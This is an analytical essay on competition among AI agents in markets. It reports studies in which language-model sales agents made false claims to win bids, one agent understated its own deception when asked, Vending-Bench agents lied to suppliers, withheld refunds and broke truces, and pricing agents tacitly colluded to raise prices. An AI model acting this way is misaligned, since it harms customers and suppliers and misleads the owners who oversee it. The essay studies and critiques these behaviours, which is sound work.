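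| Model | Bids won before revision | Bids won after | Messages with a false claim before | Messages with a false claim after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

All six models won more often and made false claims in more of their messages. Most of these claims were deliberate. In a smaller test, where the agents had permission to deceive, an explicit choice to deceive appeared in 80% of Gemini's written reflections and 60% of Qwen's.

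It is less clear that deception caused the extra wins. DeepSeek's share of messages with a false claim rose the most, by 20 percentage points, but its share of bids won rose the least. The revised instructions may also have made the agents more persuasive in honest ways, such as addressing more of the client's requirements.

The size of the improvement is also doubtful. The client's instructions required it to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. In the single-message contests that supply the "before" figures, they add up to 16% at most, and Ying and colleagues don't explain why. GPT-5's 48% after revision is about what one of two equally good bidders would be expected to win. The deception figures are also inconsistent, because when a bidder sends only one message, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of messages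 with one, but for GPT-5 they are 94% and 64%.

### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a rare newcomer that does something else fares worse. Two equally able liars bidding against each other should each win half the time, so to test stability, one would fill a market with liars, add a few equally able honest bidders, and see whether the honest ones earn less.

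The experiment involved no selection, because no bidder accumulated wealth, went bankrupt or left copies. Each agent only revised its instructions once, after a single session. Deception was also present from the start. Before any revisions, each of the six models made at least one false claim in at least 84% of its sessions.

The other versions of the revision prompt don't settle the matter either. One included advice to win by being the best option and a warning that lies would ruin an agent's reputation. Gemini won every bid after this advice in the smaller test of ten scenarios. But Gemini and Kimi still averaged 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. Fewer of their messages contained false claims, but those messages contained more of them. The test therefore has no honest group to compare with the liars, so Gemini's wins don't show that honest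 agents can compete.

Agents advised to deceive seemed to apply the advice more widely. Ying and colleagues let agents revise their instructions in one scenario and then tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after advice to deceive, but Qwen won only 67%, about three fewer, after advice to be honest.

Clients in the experiment also never learned the truth, so a bidder who made a false claim risked losing only the current contract, and only if the claim made the client suspicious. With $L$ close to zero, the profitability condition already predicts that deception will pay. In a real version of the online shop contract, a client promised delivery in 14 days would see on day 15 that the shop had not been delivered. If the client paid anyway, the junior developer would make a $1,500 profit. If the client refused to pay, the developer would lose the $3,500 it had spent.

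GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor, which could bias the results if it made the same mistakes in both roles. Ying and colleagues compared its judgments with people's in 50 sessions. The people agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time and usually agreed with the auditor about which messages were deceptive. This makes the counts of false claims more credible, but the simulated clients still didn't suffer the consequences of a bad choice.

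Owners should be wary of relying on agents to report their own deception. After neutral advice or advice to be honest, the agents correctly identified all of their deceptive statements when asked. After advice to deceive, Gemini missed about 33% of its deceptive statements and Qwen missed about 30%. Some agents admitted to deception but excused it. Kimi, for example, described giving misleading information about its alternatives as bluffing, which it considered a normal part of bargaining.

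### Models trained to win an audience

An owner can also change the model itself by training it on whatever sold best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred.

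El and Zou compared two training methods. The first trained the model only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages. The first method resembles selection, because only preferred messages shape the next version of the model. But the changes happen inside one model, with no competition for capital.

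The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, which the table shows separately. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and original models' pitches equally.

| Model and training | Win rate against the original model | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before → after |
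|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The 14.0% rise is the relative change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 pitches in a test set of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation three times and found the same rate for the original and trained models in two of the checks, so the whole average difference comes from the other one. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more in relative terms, but its pitches barely gained popularity, so the extra false claims apparently didn't help it sell.

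The evidence was stronger with a second set of simulated customers, whom El and Zou described by traits such as age, education and income instead of by short biographies. With these customers, text feedback raised Llama's win rate to 57.1% and the share of its pitches flagged for misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%. All three checks found an increase in misrepresentation.

The clearest effect was on social media. With the first audience, text feedback raised the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, and its posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model's. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78. But training for popularity doesn't always make a model less truthful. Llama's posts also became more popular after training, while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

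El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so what appeals to simulated buyers can also appeal to real ones. But at most a few per cent of the descriptions contained false claims, so the result doesn't show that those claims caused the preference.

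None of the buyers in these tests received the product, so they couldn't discover a false claim and complain. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications and so reduce the problem.

### Lies in the vending business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests language models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agents order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of which act against the agents' interests. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Both versions rank agents by their final bank balance.

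Lying to suppliers sometimes saved a lot of money. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month only from that company, and received a 40% discount. In fact it had been buying from competitors. It placed only one more order with that supplier, which therefore had little chance to retaliate.

The model also avoided paying refunds and, in its review of the year, listed this as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Futurism reports that it finished with just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro had just under $5,500. The unpaid refunds can account for only part of the difference.

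Results from later Claude models don't show that liars usually earn more.

| Model and date | Deception | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | False claims to suppliers, unpaid refunds | Well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | None found | Worse than earlier Claude models |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Invented a competing supplier's quote | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
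| Opus 5, July 2026 | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds, broke agreements | About $7,000 in the Arena, behind GPT-5.6 Sol |

Opus 4.8 is the best evidence that honesty can reduce profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessors but less successful, and found no deception, although the model did join some price agreements. The following month, however, Opus 4.8 finished ahead of the newer Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

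Opus 5 deceived more people than its competitors did but didn't finish first. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across six Arena contests it invented quotes, paid customers $8.54 in refunds, and broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't entirely honest either, and its lead of about $400 over Opus 5 could easily be luck.

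These comparisons can't isolate the effect of lying on profit, because the models also differ in how well they run a business. Opus 5 came first when agents ran their businesses alone, with an average balance of about $11,182, and it might have done so without lying. A better test would be to run the same model many times with and without a rule against false claims, then compare the balances. The result would still depend on how the simulated suppliers and customers react to being cheated.

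The reference page *Andon Labs* quotes an Arena prompt, used to test Claude Mythos Preview, that told agents they were competing and threatened the less profitable ones with shutdown. Nobody copied the winners' prompts, and any deception may have been a response to the threat.

### When honest agents keep their share

An honest agent can keep its share of a market only if it can offer something buyers want. In the online shop contract, neither developer could honestly meet the client's terms, so an honest bid could win only if the client relaxed them or the other bidder was honest too. Where honest agents can compete, they keep their share only if buyers discover lies often enough and the agents that lied bear the losses before their owners choose which agents to copy.

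Most markets have both one-off and repeat buyers. In the phone case example, suppose buyers can't get refunds or warn others, and repeat buyers have a 50% chance of discovering the lie after each purchase. The honest agent earns more in the long run if at least a sixth of visitors are potential repeat buyers. But the more one-off buyers there are, the longer the honest agent takes to pull ahead. If half of visitors would never return, the liar stays ahead until the fourth month.

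Honest and deceptive agents may also coexist, because buyers have less reason to check claims when most sellers are honest. Suppose a deceived buyer loses $20, and a $1 check always exposes a lie and makes it unprofitable. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one seller in 20 lies. Liars can therefore spread unchecked until they pass that share, when buyers start checking and the liars lose money. The share of liars should stay near 5% or fluctuate around it, leaving honest agents with most of the market. If the check cost $15, liars could spread to 75% of sellers. If it cost more than $20, nobody would check and honest agents could vanish.

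Selection among buyers may help too. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 did poorly in the vending business mainly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid a supplier before receiving the order details. If owners drop such agents, the ones that remain will be more suspicious and harder to deceive. But sellers may also adapt. El and Zou expect companies to increasingly train sales agents to persuade other AI agents, and expect this training to carry over well to real sales because the customers in both cases are language models.

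Frequent discovery of lies doesn't protect honest agents if the losses fall on someone other than the liar. El and Zou note that the public usually bears the harm from deceptive marketing, unless a court holds the company liable. A company might pay a $50,000 fine for one agent's false claims but record it under legal costs. The agent's account would still show only its sales, and the company could copy its prompt next.

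## Why selection by relative profit works against collusion

Sellers can also exploit buyers without lying to them, for instance by agreeing on prices, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the vending business. Such collusion raises sellers' joint profits by holding prices above the competitive level. Selection by relative profit still works against it, because an agent gains share only by earning more than its rivals, and breaking the agreement is often the easiest way to do that.

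### Earning much and earning more

Suppose two agents, H and J, sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how many units to sell, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell.

| Situation | H's output | J's output | Price | H's profit | J's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both collude | 30 | 30 | $60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| H breaks the agreement | 45 | 30 | $45 | $2,025 | $1,350 |
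| Single-round equilibrium | 40 | 40 | $40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| H expands further | 50 | 40 | $30 | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| Both sell 60 | 60 | 60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| H cuts back from 60 | 30 | 60 | $30 | $900 | $1,800 |

When each agent sells 30 units, together they earn as much as the market allows. H has two reasons to break the agreement, since selling 45 units raises its profit and puts it ahead of J.

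These two aims conflict when each agent sells 40 units. Neither agent can earn more by changing only its own output, so $40 is the competitive price. But if H sells 50 units, it earns $100 less and J earns $400 less. If both had $10,000 before the round and keep what they earn, H ends with 50.7% of their combined wealth, compared with 50% if it had maximised its own profit.

If H sells $x_H$ units and J sells $x_J$, H's lead over J in a round is

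$$(120-x_H-x_J)(x_H-x_J)=(120x_H-x_H^2)-(120x_J-x_J^2).$$

Both agents get the same price, so whichever sells more earns more as long as the price is above zero. On the right side, H's output appears only in the first bracket, which is largest when H sells 60 units. An agent therefore gets its biggest lead by selling 60 units, whatever its rival does. If both do this, the price falls to zero, which is also their marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

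From there, neither agent can get ahead of the other by changing its output. H could earn $900 by cutting its output to 30 units, but J would earn $1,800 from the higher price. If H sold more than 60 units, the price would stay at zero and their profits would remain equal.

### Spite in small populations

*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) used this gap to challenge Friedman's claim that profit maximisation sums up the conditions for survival. A firm with market power can give up some profit and harm its profit-maximising rivals more than itself. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but still more likely to survive than its rivals.

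Biologists call this spite, which *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) defines as the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. An agent can have the same effect without a spiteful motive, for example if its prompt tells it to sell 50 units.

Spite can become very profitable if it bankrupts rivals, but it keeps prices low only while rivals remain. Suppose each agent costs $1,300 a round to run, so both clear $300 at the competitive price. If H always sells 50 units, J's most profitable reply is to sell 35, which earns $1,225 before that cost, so J loses $75 a round. H clears $450, more than before, because J sells less. If J goes bankrupt and nobody replaces it, H's 50 units will sell for $70 each, which is more than the colluders charged.

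Spite also works best when the injured rival makes up much of the competition. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the biologists' test of evolutionary stability from infinite populations to finite ones. Suppose $N$ agents sell in separate two-seller markets, and selection compares each agent with the average of all the others. An agent that expands its output harms only the rival in its own market. Setting the effect of a small expansion on its lead to zero gives the stable output,

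$$x=\frac{120}{3-\frac{1}{N-1}}.$$

This is 60 units with two agents, 45 with four, and about 40.7 with 20, which is barely above the single-round equilibrium. The last figure is so low because the spiteful agent doesn't harm the 18 agents in other markets, and they get ahead of it. In the standard replicator equation, which assumes a very large population, spite can't evolve. Morgan and Steiglitz therefore propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes.

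So the effect of selection on AI sellers depends partly on which sellers their owner compares. An owner who replaces the poorer of two sellers in each town selects for spite, while one who ranks all the sellers in the country mostly doesn't.

### Copying the most profitable seller

Sellers can drive the price down to marginal cost even if none of them intends to harm anyone. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997), Vega-Redondo proved that when a fixed number of sellers tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment, they all choose the output at which price equals marginal cost in the long run.

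In the two-seller market, for example, H and J start by selling 30 units each, and then H tries 45. H earns $2,025 and J earns $1,350, so J copies H, and both now earn $1,350. Next, one of them tries 60 and earns $900 while the other earns $675. After the other copies this, both earn nothing. Each copier chose the output that had just earned the most, but copying it pushed the price down.

Experiments with lower output don't spread. If H cuts its output from 45 units to 30, it still earns $1,350, while J's profit rises to $2,025. H now trails J, so it copies J by going back to 45. An owner who ran both sellers and kept replacing the poorer one with a copy of the richer one could therefore go from earning $3,600 a round to nothing.

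*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to some price-setting markets, to contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize, and to the use of shared resources.

However, the proof assumes that all sellers have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, found that it fails with even the slightest difference in costs. Suppose H has no costs, J pays $1 per unit, and both sell 50 units. If H cuts its output to 49, it earns $1,029 and J earns $1,000. J then copies the cut, so output can drift down as well as up. In the long run, every outcome in which all sellers choose the same output occurs some of the time. Yet when Apesteguia and colleagues tested this with human participants, the outcome in which price equals marginal cost still predicted behaviour well.

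### Colluding groups can grow faster

Collusion does better when selection acts between markets. Suppose some agents always sell 30 units and others always sell 40. When the two types meet, the 40-unit agent earns $2,000 and the other $1,500. But two 30-unit agents earn $1,800 each when they meet, compared with $1,600 each for two 40-unit agents.

If owners use profits to set up copies of their agents and the copies enter markets at random, the 40-unit agents take over. This result can reverse if copies often share a market with their own type. Suppose owners pair some fraction of agents with their own type and the rest meet at random. A few 30-unit agents can spread if this fraction exceeds one third, and they take over completely if it exceeds one half. An owner who copies the most profitable pair of sellers into each new market raises the fraction to 100%, which selects for collusion even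 if the owner never asked for it.

Investors can have a similar effect. Dixon (2000) modelled an economy of many separate markets in which capital markets force firms to earn at least average profits in the long run. If every pair of sellers is at the single-round equilibrium, all of them earn the average of $1,600. Once one pair happens to collude, the average rises, and all the others fall below it and have to change. Dixon concludes that this pressure enforces collusion even though the firms in each market have no agreement, explicit or implicit.

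Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002) compared rules that set a firm's output according to its rival's previous output. A rule that nearly maximised profit won a tournament between them. But when the more profitable rules became more common, the population moved strongly towards collusion, unless there was too much noise.

### Matching a rival, or ignoring it

Punishment can also protect colluders. Suppose J always sells as many units as H sold in the previous round. If H raises its output from 30 units to 45, it earns $675 more than J in the first round. From the next round both sell 45, and H's lead stops growing. Against a rival that kept selling 30 units, H's lead would grow by another $675 every round.

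In the formula for H's lead, J's output is always H's previous output, so over many rounds all the terms cancel except those for H's first and latest outputs. As long as neither agent sells more than 60 units, matching therefore keeps H from getting more than $900 ahead, however long the market runs. The slides *Imitation Dynamics in Cournot Games with Heterogenous Players* cite a more general 2014 result by Duersch and colleagues, which is that this kind of copying is essentially unbeatable in a broad class of games.

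Sellers may also reach the collusive price without watching each other. *Through Trial and Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) studies sellers that know only their own output and profit. Each keeps changing its output in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses when its profit falls. If H and J both cut their output from 40 units to 39, each earns $1,638 instead of $1,600, so both cut again. They continue until they drop below 30 units, where further cuts reduce profit. The paper proves that this process converges to the highest joint profit without coordination or punishment.

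The sellers have to change their output at the same time, though. If H alone cuts its output to 39, its profit falls to $1,599, so it raises its output again. When sellers take turns, the process leads to the single-round equilibrium instead.

### People who can see their rivals' profits

Economists have tested these ideas in laboratory experiments where people play sellers. Nobody went bankrupt or left copies of themselves, so the experiments tested imitation and learning by individuals, not reinvestment. The researchers paid participants according to their own profits, with no reward for beating a rival.

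In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) put 120 people into four-seller markets for 40 rounds and varied what they knew. Total output would be 49.5 under full collusion, 79.2 at the single-round equilibrium and 99 if price equalled marginal cost.

| Knowledge of demand and costs | Information about rivals | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---:|
| Full | Total output only | 82.6 |
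| Full | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Partial | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| None | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |
| None | None | 93.6 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. Both groups had a calculator that worked out their most profitable output, but those who also saw their rivals' individual profits sold more. The 138.9 figure probably reflects confusion more than copying, since those participants lost money in almost every round.

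The participants in the last row saw only their own profits, yet they sold far more than the trial-and-error theory predicts. They had started with very high outputs and were still cutting back, so 40 rounds may have been too few. In a computer simulation of the same market, sellers that learned by trial and error, with occasional random changes, settled at a total of about 57, close to full collusion.

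In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003) tested whether it matters whom people copy. They used the same demand as H and J's market but with three sellers, so the single-round equilibrium is 30 units each and the price reaches zero when each seller produces 40. The 162 participants chose among five outputs between 20 and 40 units and met new rivals in each of 60 rounds.

In theory, sellers who copy their own rivals end up selling 40 units each. Those who copy sellers in the same position in other markets end up at 30, because a seller that expands beyond 30 visibly earns less than its counterparts elsewhere. Participants who saw only their own rivals sold 33.0 units on average, those who saw only their counterparts sold 30.3, and those who saw both sold 31.7. These differences are statistically significant and in the predicted order, but even the first group moved only about 30%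 of the way from 30 to 40. The 30.3 average is weak evidence that people had found the equilibrium, since choosing among the five outputs at random would give an average of 29.8.

People don't always copy, either. Between 58% and 73% of choices in this experiment repeated an output that the participant had just seen, and some of those matches would have happened by chance. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, also found that people didn't copy more when the task became harder. Participants' choices changed mainly because they were disoriented and found the most profitable reply less often.

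Even people who start by copying the most profitable rival may stop. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, shortened each round to four seconds so that 72 participants could play 1,200 rounds in under two hours. The participants saw their rivals' outputs and profits but didn't know how the market set the price. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment, repeated this experiment with a different demand curve and with markets of two or four sellers. The table gives output per seller, using the median for Friedman and colleagues and the mean for Oechssler and colleagues.

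| Experiment | Sellers | First 50 rounds | Last 400 rounds | Full collusion | Single-round equilibrium | Price equals marginal cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Friedman and colleagues | 2 | 4.54 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Friedman and colleagues | 3 | 3.46 | 2.08 | 0.10 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 2 | 37.2 | 29.3 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 4 | 29.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 19.8 | 24.8 |

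All four groups began well above the equilibrium output, as in the shorter experiments. Output then fell, and with two or three sellers it dropped below the equilibrium to collusive levels. Friedman and colleagues estimate that participants first copied the most profitable rival and later matched their rivals' average output, with some trial and error throughout. Matching punished sellers who raised output and rewarded those who cut it. Few participants learned which output would earn them the most in a single round, so they colluded without understanding the market well.

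Three of the six two-seller markets run by Oechssler and colleagues sustained full collusion. None of the six four-seller markets did so permanently, and three of them stayed close to the output at which price equals marginal cost. A seller that cuts its output in a four-seller market raises the price for all three rivals, and it falls behind them in profit unless they also cut their output.

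## Which language-model sellers profit from high prices

Language-model sellers can hold prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. But when researchers put different models in one market, the model that kept its price high often earned less than the models that slightly undercut it.

### From trial and error to GPT-4

The first evidence came from software simpler than language models. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other. A Q-learning algorithm learns by trial and error, estimating how much profit each possible price will eventually bring and updating its estimates after every round. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the algorithms learned to keep prices high, punish a rival that cut its price, and then return to the high price.

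Such algorithms need very long training, whereas a language model can start setting prices at once. Fish and colleagues showed in 2024 that two sellers running GPT-4 also reach high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and its own notes, but not the formula that determined its sales. It could communicate with its rival only through prices. Both versions of the prompt told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, but were much higher under the one that warned against undermining profitability.

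Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same pattern, but weaker. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the second. A sentence that an owner might add to the prompt without much thought can therefore determine whether this model's prices end up high.

### Four models in one market

Lee tested markets in which sellers run different models. Each market had four sellers with costs of $1 per unit, and a seller's sales fell smoothly as its price rose relative to the others' prices. At the competitive price of $1.33, each seller would earn about $82 per 1,000 potential customers. If all four charged $2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each would earn about $201. We can call this $119 difference the monopoly gain. Lee measured collusion by how much of it the sellers captured.

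Sellers have a strong incentive to cut prices. If three sellers charge $2.05 and the fourth charges $1.50, the fourth earns about $340 and the others earn about $80 each.

Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano), with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds. The table gives the percentage of the monopoly gain that each model's sellers earned in the last 50 rounds. In entries that pair a model with itself, that model ran all four sellers. In the other entries, each of the two models ran two sellers.

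| Model | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 72% | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude | 95% | 79% | 27% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 87% | 39% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT | 17% | −32% | −48% | −15% |

Claude and Gemini each colluded well with their own copies, and DeepSeek much less. GPT got a negative result by pricing too high rather than by competing. When it ran all four sellers, its prices averaged $2.62, so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. Gemini made the same mistake in four of its 20 runs, in which all the sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

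Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then typically fell for about 30 rounds and levelled off, unless GPT was in the market. Prices tended to settle higher in markets with Gemini, and the models competing with it benefited most. In markets with DeepSeek, for example, Gemini's sellers charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged $1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek 87% of the monopoly gain and Gemini 59%. The gap persisted because Gemini rarely retaliated. After round 30, it cut its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

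The same ranking appeared in all six pairings. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Claude's lead over Gemini was small, and the two tied in 14 of 20 runs. With one seller per model, Claude earned 16%, slightly more than DeepSeek's 12%, while Gemini earned 9% and GPT lost 29%.

### What selection would do with these profits

Lee's sellers had no capital and could not go bankrupt, so any conclusion about selection is an inference from their average profits. In the simplest case, sellers keep what they earn. In the market that Gemini shares with DeepSeek, each DeepSeek seller earns about $186 a round per 1,000 potential customers and each Gemini seller about $152. DeepSeek's share of the wealth would therefore settle at 55%, and both models would survive. Unlike in the betting pool, extra money doesn't increase a seller's weight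 in this market, so the gap compounds only if profits pay for copies or new shops.

If each seller costs $160 a round to run, Gemini's sellers lose $8 a round and eventually go bankrupt, while DeepSeek's make a profit of $26. But DeepSeek's profit depends on Gemini keeping the price up. If the owner replaces the Gemini sellers with copies of DeepSeek, all four sellers will each earn only $110 a round before running costs and lose $50 after them.

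An owner who repeatedly replaced the less profitable model in a single market with copies of the more profitable one would therefore tend to end up with DeepSeek and lower prices. In a market that starts with all four models, however, Claude's and DeepSeek's profits are too close to predict which model would spread first.

Selection across many markets would probably have the opposite effect. Suppose sellers always enter markets in pairs that run the same model, the pairs meet at random, and profits pay for new pairs. A model's growth then depends on its average profit over all the markets it enters. If the four models start out equally common, Gemini averages 68% of the monopoly gain, Claude 57%, DeepSeek 44% and GPT −20%. Gemini therefore grows fastest, even though it earns less than Claude and DeepSeek whenever it meets them.

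If the percentages in the table stayed the same, GPT would disappear first, followed by DeepSeek, which does badly once Claude is common. The population would settle at roughly 28% Gemini and 72% Claude, and both would earn over 80% of the monopoly gain. Schaffer's spiteful sellers also did worse when selection was across many markets.

GPT does poorly under either kind of selection, and prices would be steadier without it. Prices settled in only six of the 60 runs that paired GPT with another model, compared with 50 of the 60 that paired two of the other three models.

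These projections are only as reliable as the averages behind them, and results varied widely between runs. Beside DeepSeek, Claude earns 27% and another DeepSeek seller earns 24%, a gap that could easily be chance. The broader result doesn't depend on that gap, because beside Claude, DeepSeek earns only 39% while another Claude seller earns 79%.

### Do differences between sellers protect customers?

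Lee found that mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Sellers captured 31% of the monopoly gain on average in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive, at 2%.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with pairs of sellers that ran an open DeepSeek model. They varied the agents' patience by telling some to care almost as much about future profit as current profit and others to care only about the current round. They also varied model size and which agents could see their rival's past prices. The table gives typical prices once they had settled, and the profits per 1,000 potential customers that the demand formula implies at those prices.

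| First seller and second seller | Prices | Profits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patient and patient | $1.80, $1.80 | $327, $327 |
| Patient and short-sighted | $1.65, $1.60 | $263, $297 |
| Short-sighted and short-sighted | $1.47, $1.47 | $222, $222 |
| Sees rival's prices and does not | $1.55, $1.60 | $277, $248 |
| Larger model and smaller model | $1.75, $1.80 | $343, $300 |

Keppo and colleagues found that two patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level of $1.47. Prices averaged 10% above that level when only one seller was patient, and 7% above it when only one could see its rival's prices. When the sellers' models differed in size, prices were still 21% above it. These results fit Lee's better than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because Lee gave every model the same instructions and information, and Keppo and colleagues found that only differences in these lowered prices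 much.

Patience leads to the same split as Lee's models. When a patient seller competes with a short-sighted one, the short-sighted seller earns 13% more, so an owner who replaced whichever earned less would select for short-sightedness. But a patient seller earns more than a short-sighted one would against the same rival, whether that rival is patient ($327 rather than $297) or short-sighted ($263 rather than $222). If sellers met at random in many markets and their profits paid for copies of them, patience and high prices would spread.

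The larger model is an exception to the rule that leaders earn less. It held its price steady while the smaller model experimented. Once the smaller model had settled on a price, the larger one undercut it by about five cents. Ending up with the higher price reduces a seller's profit, whether or not that seller led.

In the study by Keppo and colleagues, prices were about 23% above the competitive level with four sellers and about 15% above it with five. Keppo and colleagues report 11% and 3% because they compared these prices with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers enter, to $1.33 with four and about $1.31 with five. With three sellers, the average price of $2.00 was exactly the monopoly price. Extra competitors therefore protected customers less than one would conclude from the reported percentages, although five sellers never settled on a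 stable price.

When some of the tests were repeated with GPT-5 mini, two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, and a patient and a short-sighted seller averaged $2.00. The monopoly price for two sellers is about $1.93, so the difference in patience brought prices closer to it and probably increased the sellers' combined profit.

### What the sellers can see

The same model can keep prices high in one program and compete in another. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents running Gemini 3 Flash sell identical goods to customers who all bought from the cheapest seller. In one version, the agent read the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. In the other, it read a summary of its own results at each price and, once every 25 rounds, chose the probabilities that a program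 used to draw its prices.

Two agents of the first kind left customers only 15% of the value that trade created. Two of the second kind left them 95%.

To find out which feature was responsible, Bichler and colleagues changed each feature separately in a market with differentiated products, with five runs per version. Hiding the rival's prices cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Letting the agent choose probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Their main results don't separate the effect of acting less often from the effects of the other changes.

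The agent that acted every 25 rounds also did well against four ordinary learning algorithms. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each, it took 71% to 72% of the profit. The algorithms were still experimenting with high prices, and the agent quickly learned to charge less.

An owner who replaced the losing algorithms with copies of the agent would earn less, because the agent profits by undercutting slower rivals and each replacement removes one. In the markets with learning algorithms, customers kept 72% to 84% of the value, so the agent earned roughly 12% to 20% of it. When two copies compete, customers keep 95% and each copy earns 2.5%.

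A seller that keeps prices high can earn less than a faster rival. One algorithm used its rival's price to calculate what it would have earned at every price it could have set. It stayed just below the prices of an agent that priced high, and took 71% of their combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell.

Bichler and colleagues also paired language-model agents that received different information. In one run, an agent with the full record charged the maximum price throughout the last 100 rounds. Its rival, which received a summary, matched that price two thirds of the time, charged slightly less otherwise, and earned 66% of the profit. They ran each pairing only once, and in some of the others the agent with the full record earned more.

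### What happens after a price cut

A high price is more likely to survive selection if cutting it doesn't raise profit. Fish and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4 sellers expect rivals to retaliate against price cuts. The sellers' prices tended to follow their rivals' earlier prices, and adding worries about a price war to an agent's notes made it charge more.

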